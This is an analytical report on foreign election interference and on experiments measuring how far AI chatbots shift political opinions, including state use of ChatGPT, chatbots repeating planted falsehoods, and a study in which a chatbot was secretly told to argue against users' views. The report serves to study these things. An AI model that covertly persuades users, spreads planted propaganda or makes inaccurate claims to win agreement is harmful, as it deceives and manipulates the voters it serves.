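These measures also reduced the election's legitimacy somewhat. The two excluded parties had almost no time to appeal, and their supporters had only a weekend to choose an alternative. Officials opened only two polling stations in Russia, where many Moldovans live, and far more in Western Europe. They cited security, but the arrangement also suited the governing party. Still, the main pro-Russian bloc stayed on the ballot and won seats, and nobody had to cancel votes already cast. Moldova could act earlier and more narrowly than Romania because the police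 could show who had paid whom.

### How many votes moved

In both countries, the side that received foreign help also had substantial domestic support. A week after Georgescu's win, three far-right parties together took about 32 percent of the vote in Romania's parliamentary election. Simion won 41 percent in May, when Georgescu was not on the ballot, although anger over the annulment may have contributed. In Gagauzia, where many people speak Russian and have long favored close ties with Moscow, about 95 percent of voters rejected the EU amendment.

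If the campaign for Georgescu added only 2.3 points, Levin's average for covert help, he would have reached the run-off without it, no matter which candidates those votes went to instead. But that average may be a poor guide to an unknown candidate in a crowded first round, where voters can switch between similar candidates without changing their politics. TikTok may have helped him take several times that share from other protest candidates. Nobody ran a panel survey like the one on Russian tweets in 2016, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the fake accounts from that of Georgescu's own appeal, the genuine volunteers and the hijacked Liberal campaign.

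The Moldovan figures are firmer, but they are counts of payments. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 68* (2026), the chair of the French National Assembly's foreign affairs committee spoke in April 2026 of Russian influence over 300,000 to 350,000 Moldovan votes, "often successfully". He gave no source. On the night of the referendum, Sandu had given the lower figure, 300,000, as the number of votes that criminal groups had *tried* to buy.

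If all 138,000 recipients had switched from "yes" to "no" because of the money, the scheme would have shifted the vote share by about nine points. If one in ten had switched, the shift would have been a little under one point, and "yes" would have won with about 51.3 percent without the scheme. The ballot is secret, so recipients could take the money and vote as they liked, and Shor's organisers had a strong incentive to recruit people who already opposed the EU. But some recipients may have persuaded relatives or brought out people who would have stayed at home, and the police may not have found everyone who took cash.

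## How states have used AI in election operations

The Romanian and Moldovan operations ran mostly on volunteers, old accounts and cash, in a year when many experts had expected AI to disrupt elections around the world. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects some of the warnings, including one commentator's prediction of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a large survey of AI researchers, 79 percent were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that never happened.

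### Counts of AI fakes in 2024

After the elections, Simon and Altay, who had doubted the warnings from the start, gathered counts from researchers, fact-checkers and platforms and found few AI fakes.

| Election | Material counted | AI-made share or number |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | Fewer than 24, about 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% |
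| United States | False claims tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| United Kingdom | Viral AI fakes | 16 cases |
| EU and France combined | Viral AI fakes | 11 cases |

The Indian figure is the most useful, because the researchers started from messages that had already spread widely. The figures from fact-checkers may be too low, because fact-checkers choose which claims to examine and can't easily tell whether a person or an AI system wrote ordinary text.

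In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in a database kept by the magazine *WIRED* and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Those included parodies, translated speeches and a voice clone used by a candidate who had laryngitis. They estimated that each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. For example, a voice impersonator could have recorded the robocall in which a fake Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have many gaps, but their main argument doesn't depend on it. They argue that AI makes false material cheaper to produce but not to distribute, and that distribution is the bottleneck.

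Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on the 2024 elections but not subtler ones. They argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers, the results would have departed noticeably from the polls. This argument is strong against an effect of ten points but weak against one of two or three, which is about the size Levin found for past interventions and no larger than an ordinary polling error.

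The models available in 2024 were also much weaker than those of 2026, so the reviews are better evidence about distribution, which has changed less, than about how good an AI system's messages can be.

### The Slovak recording

The most famous deepfake of the period appeared two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss election fraud with a well-known journalist. Both quickly denied having the conversation, but Slovak law restricts media discussion of the election in the last days of a campaign. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former president of the Supreme Court, shared a link to the clip with his more than 10,000 Telegram followers. Šimečka then lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine.

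The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) states that the fake "swung" the result. Much of the speculation rested on the exit polls, which had shown Šimečka ahead. But exit polls are taken from people who have just voted, and by then the recording had been circulating for two days. Any votes it changed would already have been in the exit polls, so it can't explain why they differed from the count. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, offer the simpler explanation that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them.

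They also describe Slovaks as receptive to Fico's message. Only 18 percent trusted their government before the election, and in a 2020 survey nearly four in five regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother.

The margin also makes it unlikely that the recording decided the election. Fico's party finished about five points ahead of Šimečka's, a gap of roughly 148,000 votes, so some 74,000 people would have had to switch from one to the other to change which came first. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reported that tens of thousands of people heard the recording, which means most of them would have had to switch.

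The audience may have been larger than that, since the clip also spread through chain emails and Telegram channels, where nobody can count listeners reliably. De Nadal and Jančárik think researchers have been too quick to assume that such material reaches few people. But uncertainty about the audience's size is not evidence that the clip had a large effect. Even *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper that gives the recording a key role in Fico's win, describes its own analysis as speculative for lack of data.

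### How operators use AI

Much of what states now do with AI happens before anything reaches the public, so counting deepfakes misses most of it. Drozdiak (2026) reports in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* that operators from the three countries have used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told her that the tools can help foreign governments identify audiences and work out how to make their interference more effective.

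AI also reduces the number of skilled people an operation needs. The Internet Research Agency had to find staff who could pass as Americans. In 2024, Indian parties used AI to translate campaign material for a country with more than 22 languages, and a foreign operator could do the same. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes C. Shawn Eib, an investigator at the disinformation-tracking firm Alethea, who says lower costs are letting many more firms sell propaganda services.

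Some of the output is still fairly crude. One pro-Russian group experimented with AI while imitating news organisations such as ABC and Politico. In August 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts that had produced posts and promoted a fake "sovereignty" index, according to *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026).

Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, makes fakes with AI and emails them to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers, asking whether they are real, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. Its operators would apparently rather have a respected outlet debunk their material than have nobody see it. The tactic suggests that attention is still hard to get even when fakes cost almost nothing to produce.

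### Whether AI improved a real operation

The best measurement of AI's effect on an actual campaign comes from DCWeekly, a website that the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after its operators began using generative AI, and found that it published more afterward, on a wider range of subjects. ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that output about doubled and that the study examined nearly 23,000 articles.

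The researchers then showed people articles from both periods in a survey experiment and found the later ones about as persuasive as the earlier ones. Doubling output at the same quality is a real saving for the operators, but AI may not have caused all of the growth, since the researchers could only compare the site with its own past.

But if each article is no more persuasive than before, publishing more articles changes more votes only if they reach more people. Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people saw the articles outside their experiment.

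*Generative Propaganda* (2025), an interview study of Taiwan and India, found that influencers and political consultants tended to use AI openly, or to flatter their own side, because deceiving people carried legal and reputational risks. It also concluded that social context largely determines whether content catches on. The legal and reputational risks probably restrain states less, because a foreign operator working under a false name has less reputation to lose, but social context limits states at least as much.

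### The false fronts of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian group worked in Latin America mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but some of its activity seemed intended to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented person named Mia Clark. The center presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in the region.

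Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre employed local people who seem to have had no idea they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was research these employees had done in good faith, not AI text. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that they used it mostly to write reports to an unknown superior.

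The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and offered articles to news outlets under those names. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the network posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began in 2026. The operators also used ChatGPT to write social media comments in bulk, but these seem to have attracted little attention.

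OpenAI looked into the campaigns that the operators had described to their superiors and found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Some of the Russian claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on a six-level scale, the highest level of any operation it has disrupted. The scale ranks how far a campaign spreads beyond its starting point, for example into the mainstream press, but does not measure how many people changed their minds.

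The operators also claimed that their work had drawn a response from a member of the European Parliament. Like the managers of the Internet Research Agency, they had a motive to exaggerate, so their reports are weak evidence of success.

Both groups had access to ChatGPT but still depended on other people for their audience. They spread invented material through news outlets, much as the GRU had spread stolen material through WikiLeaks and the American press in 2016. The Russians also used local researchers for work that ChatGPT could have imitated, presumably because real employees and original research made the centre more believable.

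These employees were not local partners in Levin's sense, because they did not know whom they were helping and had no party or candidate to offer. Much of the activity would also not count as electoral intervention, because it was meant to change opinions of Ukraine or the Iran war rather than to help a particular contestant.

### Falsehoods in chatbot answers

AI systems can also help spread propaganda when they answer ordinary questions. A chatbot that searches the web summarises the pages it finds. When a rumour is new, most of those pages may come from the people spreading it, so the chatbot can repeat a falsehood without indicating where it came from. Propagandists can exploit this by publishing pages for chatbots to find, a practice sometimes called grooming.

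On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas for the midterms, a video with links to Russia falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from it. Jessica Brandt, who led the US government's work on foreign influence during the 2024 election, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

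Brandt argues that a chatbot repeating a fake gives it more credibility than any social media post could. That is plausible, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rumour is often trying to check it. The false answer also reaches undecided or curious people whom the tweets of 2016 mostly missed. But only people who ask receive it, and many of them have already heard the accusation. The case shows that the method works technically. Its effect on votes would depend on how many Texans asked, what they read, and whether they believed it, and there seem to be no public figures for any of these.

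### The 2026 midterms

Two weeks before the vote of 3 November, US intelligence agencies gave Congress a classified assessment of foreign threats. Most of what the public knows about it comes from two Democrats, Warner and Representative Jim Himes, whose descriptions Matishak (2026) reported in *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*. They said Russia was trying to hurt the Democrats and weaken confidence in the election, China was running targeted influence efforts, and Iran and North Korea were also active. No country appeared to be trying to hack voting systems. Drozdiak's sources also considered Russia the most aggressive, but it wasn't clear whether any of the three countries was using AI planning tools against the midterms.

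Meanwhile, the second Trump administration reversed many protections that earlier administrations, including Trump's first, had introduced, according to James Lindsay's *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Axios reported that by August 2025 the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign operations with private companies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, found that cooperation with US states was weakening too. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubted that the remaining system could keep up.

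Because these cuts left fewer people looking for foreign operations and fewer ways to share what they find, a lack of reported incidents after an election is less reassuring than it would have been in 2022.

The Democrats swept Congress in the 2026 midterms. Many election officials had feared a confrontation with the federal government, but Huseman (2026), in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized*, reported the day after the election that it had not happened. Experts told her that decisive margins had helped. Trump later alleged fraud, but courts and auditors found no irregularities, according to Crosscheck's *Trump’s 2026 Midterm Fraud Claims Are Contradicted by Courts and Auditors* (2026). That is good evidence that officials counted the votes correctly, but an audit can't detect whether propaganda influenced voters.

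No official assessment of foreign influence on the midterms seems to have become public by early December, and one may not appear for a long time. Spy agencies finished their review of the 2024 election in 2025, but its findings did not become public until September 2026, when *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) reported them, citing anonymous sources. The review concluded that no foreign adversary had successfully interfered, although Russia, China and Iran had all run influence campaigns.

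That conclusion may be narrower than it sounds. Lindsay distinguishes interference, which is an attempt to disrupt the vote or change the count, from influence, which includes attempts to change what voters think. If the agencies used "interference" in the same way, their conclusion does not cover whether influence campaigns swayed votes. American investigators have generally reported how common such campaigns are and how they work, but not how many votes they swayed.

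It is also hard to judge the campaign's effect from the election result. Russia opposed the Democrats, who won in a landslide. A campaign that took half a point from them nationally would have gone unnoticed in a win that large, but could still have changed the result in a few close districts.

### Operations that nobody caught

Almost everything the public knows about states' use of AI comes from detected operations. Judging all operations by these would be survivorship bias, because the best-hidden ones are missing from the record. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, accordingly describes the reports of technology companies and independent monitors as a "glimpse" of what foreign governments are doing.

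Russia's role in the Latin American operation nearly stayed hidden. The operation's website and false stories were public, but NPR notes that nobody had previously attributed some of its campaigns to Russia. The link emerged because the operators wrote their internal reports with an AI model on an American company's servers. A more careful team could have written them by hand or used a model on its own computers. A company's disclosures therefore overrepresent operators who use its products carelessly.

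Levin faced a similar problem in studying the Cold War, but by the time of his research, archives, defectors and Senate investigators had exposed many operations that escaped notice when they happened. Such exposure has hardly begun for AI-assisted operations.

Undetected operations are not necessarily changing many votes. An operator can hide who is behind a campaign, as in Romania, but a campaign that reaches millions of voters is difficult to hide from investigators. The detected operations also provide little evidence about effects, since companies can measure views and articles but not votes. DiResta (October 2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether these campaigns change public opinion is still an open question.

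Private conversations with chatbots may be an exception to the trade-off between reach and secrecy, because millions of people can have them at once and outsiders see almost none of the chatbot's replies.

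## How far chatbots move opinions in arranged conversations

Whether chatbot conversations could decide an election depends on how much they change votes. Ordinary campaigning rarely changes them. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American elections with nine new ones of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in general elections was zero. They found effects when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and measured the result immediately, but those effects faded.

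Advertisements do only slightly better when researchers make sure people watch them. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

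Chatbots have had larger effects on opinions in experiments, but the researchers recruited people to talk to the chatbots, and a real campaign would have to find its own audience.

### Candidates in three elections

The most direct evidence on opinions of candidates comes from Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues, who published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* in *Nature* in December 2025. They ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated the two main candidates, talked to a chatbot that argued for one of them, chosen at random, and then answered the same questions again. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the researchers instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the other person's views. Participants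 knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia.

| Election | Participants | Shift among the other side's supporters, on a 100-point scale | Switched their stated vote to the chatbot's candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 towards Harris, 2.3 towards Trump | About 1 in 25 |
| Canada 2025 | About 1,500 | Up to 10 | About 1 in 10 |
| Poland 2025 | About 2,100 | Up to 10 | About 1 in 10 |

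The American shifts were about four times as large as those earlier experiments found for video advertisements in 2016 and 2020. The American shifts come from Polskie Radio, the Canadian and Polish shifts from The Star (2025), the sample sizes for Canada and Poland from Scientific American, and the figures for stated votes from The Spokesman-Review.

The last column is a closer measure of votes than the rating scale, but it records what people said just after the conversation, and some people change their answers even when nobody has tried to persuade them. The effects also faded. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters to change their minds* that about a third remained after a month. At that rate, the shift towards Harris among Trump's supporters would have fallen from 3.9 points to 1.3.

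The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed the candidates' personalities. Chatbots that Lin and colleagues barred from using facts and evidence were less persuasive. But Chen and colleagues point out that such a ban may make a chatbot worse at arguing in general, so the result does not prove that facts made the difference. The chatbots also made some inaccurate claims, and Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, those supporting right-wing candidates made more of them than those supporting their opponents.

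### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues in Britain, from taxation to immigration. The version published in *Science* lists 42,357 participants, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, their opinions moved 9.4 points further than those of a control group.

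A 200-word message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by almost three points more. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers then measured how much various changes to the chatbot added to its effect on opinions. The starting points below come from the study's accepted manuscript.

| Change to the chatbot | Gain (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
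|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained them after the initial training could matter more than size. The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, yet the gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the gain the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among commercial models, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness.

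The researchers trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change the listener's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, which matched a version of GPT-4o from 2024. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a foreign operator could use a persuasive chatbot without leaving records on an AI company's servers.

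Personal information increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The models received the listener's opinion and the reasons for it and, in some versions, nine more facts, such as age and party. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. Neither result shows what a system could do with years of someone's private conversations.

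Claims presented as fact seemed to matter most. Chatbots told to provide information were more persuasive than those told to use any of seven other approaches, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's own moral values. Across the approaches, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The same methods also made the chatbots less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but only 62 percent of those from the newer GPT-4o when it was told to use information. False claims don't seem to have made it persuasive. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may have fallen because the chatbots were producing claims faster than they could get them right.

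In their 2026 comparison of leading models, Chen and colleagues found that the same instruction to provide information did not make chatbots more persuasive overall. It raised the effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot urged the person to do something, such as call a representative, but chatbots may simply make such suggestions to people who already seem convinced.

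### Chatbots against advertisements and people

Early chatbots were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Those studies used models from the GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 families, and newer models have done better.

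Chen and colleagues compared four models from 2025 with real campaign advertisements and measured the share of people who supported a policy. The chatbots raised support for charging illegal immigrants the lower college fees that state residents pay by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. The chatbots also raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, compared with about 5.9 for an advertisement. The researchers took the 5.9 figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants, because a technical fault had replaced the minimum wage advertisement with a blank page.

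People also spent much more time with the chatbots than with the advertisements. Each advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while in a typical conversation the chatbot wrote about 600 words over seven turns. The comparison shows what a campaign could gain by replacing an advertisement with a conversation, but it doesn't show that the chatbot was more persuasive per minute.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in three experiments. Participants discussed one of ten British policies by text with either an AI model or a person, without knowing which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves, and in most of the human groups the best performers could win up to £1,000.

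| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight more hours, with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
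| AI at human speed | Short, slow replies | About 9.7 |
| AI at normal speed | Instructions to provide information | About 12.9 |

No individual human persuader was reliably better than the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The AI's lead might be smaller against a real campaign team, which could paste in prepared text, as the experiment's rules did not allow. The human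 persuaders were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so the experiment does not show whether AI would beat a friend or a trusted local politician.

Listeners were poor at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, most of the effect had disappeared. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. In the simple model of persuasion used earlier, the fraction of the effect lasting until election day would therefore be about one-seventh for an AI conversation held the previous winter. The 2025 experiments suggest about two-fifths for one held a month before the vote.

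### From opinions to actions

A changed opinion matters in an election only if it changes what someone does. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, using their names and email addresses. Talking with an AI model for about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

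However, the chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Providing information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the chatbot combine all the others.

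These correlations are imprecise. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.5, and eight points leave an even wider range. The effects on signing also differed little between strategies, which makes any relationship harder to detect. The result is a good reason to doubt that chatbots would rank the same way on changing behaviour as they do on changing opinions, but it doesn't show that the two effects are unrelated.

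Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the cause, while petition signatures came mostly from people who did. A political chatbot might therefore be better at getting supporters to vote than at converting opponents, even though converting an opponent would help a campaign more. But voting takes more effort than signing a petition on a screen that is already open, and none of these experiments measured turnout.

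Chatbots have also had a short-term effect on donations. In the contest with professional canvassers, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

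### Warnings about bias and disclosure

People resist a chatbot more when they think it is biased against their party. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic belief with ChatGPT, which tried to persuade them of the consensus among economists. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. In the strongest version of this warning, they also read about the political donations or statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

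Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points. The strongest warning therefore reduced persuasion by 28 percent, and a milder one reduced it by 23 percent. The share of people who abandoned the belief entirely was 34 percent without a warning and 22 percent with one. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. A general notice that AI systems can be biased made no detectable difference.

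Most of the persuasive effect therefore remained even after a pointed warning. Learning that a chatbot worked for a foreign government might provoke a stronger backlash, like the one local partners feared during the Cold War, but the experiment did not test that. A covert operator would also try to keep voters from getting the warning.

Disclosing that the speaker is an AI seems to matter less. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to one, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

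Disclosure may instead harm the sender. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine being contacted by a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. On seven-point scales, they rated contact from an AI chatbot as 0.55 to 0.58 points less acceptable than contact from a person, and judged the organisation behind it about half a point more harshly. But they were just as willing to take part in the conversation. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot. These were reactions to a description, so they don't show how many people would reply or how much the conversation would change their opinions.

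### Why opinions of candidates move less

The chatbots moved American voters' preferences between Trump and Harris by two to four points, and opinions on British policies by around ten. Differences in the participants, the models and the questions may explain part of the gap. But according to Scientific American, the largest effect Lin and colleagues found was also on a policy rather than a candidate. It came from a separate test, with about 500 people, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs.

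Advertisements show the same pattern without any AI. The ads that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested moved voting intentions by less than a point, while the ads that Chen and colleagues used moved support for a policy by 6 to 13 points. How far people's opinions move may depend more on whether they are choosing a president or judging a single policy than on whether a person or a machine is trying to persuade them.

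One likely reason is how much people already know. As a rough illustration, suppose a person's opinion is the equally weighted average of everything they have heard on a subject. Someone who has heard *n* things and then learns *k* more gives the new material a weight of *k* / (*n* + *k*). If a chatbot makes 25 claims about an obscure policy to someone who knows five things about it, those claims make up five-sixths of what the person now knows. If the same person has heard 475 things about Donald Trump, 25 new claims about him make up only a twentieth. Real people don't weigh everything equally, but the example shows why the same number of claims could change opinions much more on one question than on another.

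The contest with debaters and canvassers gives this explanation some support. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Familiarity may also help explain why the effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States, where Trump was running for the third time, but the studies did not test this.

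A voter's choice of candidate also depends on many opinions. If a chatbot changes a voter's mind about immigration, that voter may still prefer the same candidate because of the economy, religion or party loyalty.

An AI system trying to change an election result might therefore have more success in primaries, contests between little-known candidates and referendums on technical questions than in a presidential race that voters have followed for a year.

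### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2025 that some theories of communication hold that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. If those theories are right, even a far more capable AI system might be little better at persuasion than today's models. The small effects on opinions of Trump and Harris don't establish such a limit, because they concern one unusually familiar choice. Personal information didn't help the models much, but they had so little of it that this doesn't establish a limit either.

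The rating scale can also create an apparent ceiling, because someone who already rates a policy at 90 out of 100 can move only ten points further. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those who were initially fairly favourable. Part of that difference may be due to the favourable group having less room to move up the scale.

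Testing several generations of AI models on the same issues with similar people would give better evidence of whether persuasion has a ceiling. If the models kept improving at other tasks but stopped becoming more persuasive, even after researchers tried hard to find the best instructions for each, a ceiling would be a reasonable explanation. Existing experiments don't allow that comparison. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. The newer models in the 2026 contest averaged about 13 points, but on different issues and without the method of choosing the most persuasive reply.

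The coached debaters and the AI slowed to human speed both moved opinion by just under ten points, and the best individual score was 9.9. This is the closest the data come to showing a limit. Extra skill may add little beyond that level in a short exchange of brief messages. The limit comes from the format, though, and the AI exceeded it by writing more.

Adding more claims probably has diminishing returns as well. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points. If each doubling added the same amount, going from 37 to 74 would add about 2.5 points. At some point, people would also stop reading.

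These estimates all come from short conversations, each about a single subject. A chatbot that someone uses every day could return to the same subject many times. Its effects might accumulate, or people might learn to ignore it.

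## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that people use every week can change their political opinions without their noticing. They built a chatbot, paid registered voters to use it, and secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views whenever the conversation allowed. Eight weeks of this barely changed users' opinions, while a single open attempt at persuasion in the same experiment had about ten times the effect.

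### How the experiment worked

The researchers emailed almost 5 million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 signed up, and 3,160 of them stayed active enough to enter the main experiment. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get used to it before the persuasion began. The chatbot could search the web, read files and hold spoken conversations. People who already used another chatbot could bring over their preferences.

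The issue was universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone whether or not they work. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs, money and AI. They then divided the participants at random into three groups:

- Covert persuasion (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of basic income.
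- Control (1,106 people): the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Open persuasion (632 people): the chatbot had no such instruction for eight weeks, but the final survey included one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change the person's mind about basic income.

The chatbot's hidden instruction was to make its case in only one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and not to raise the subject if it didn't fit naturally. To keep people talking, the researchers paid each participant $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

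| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
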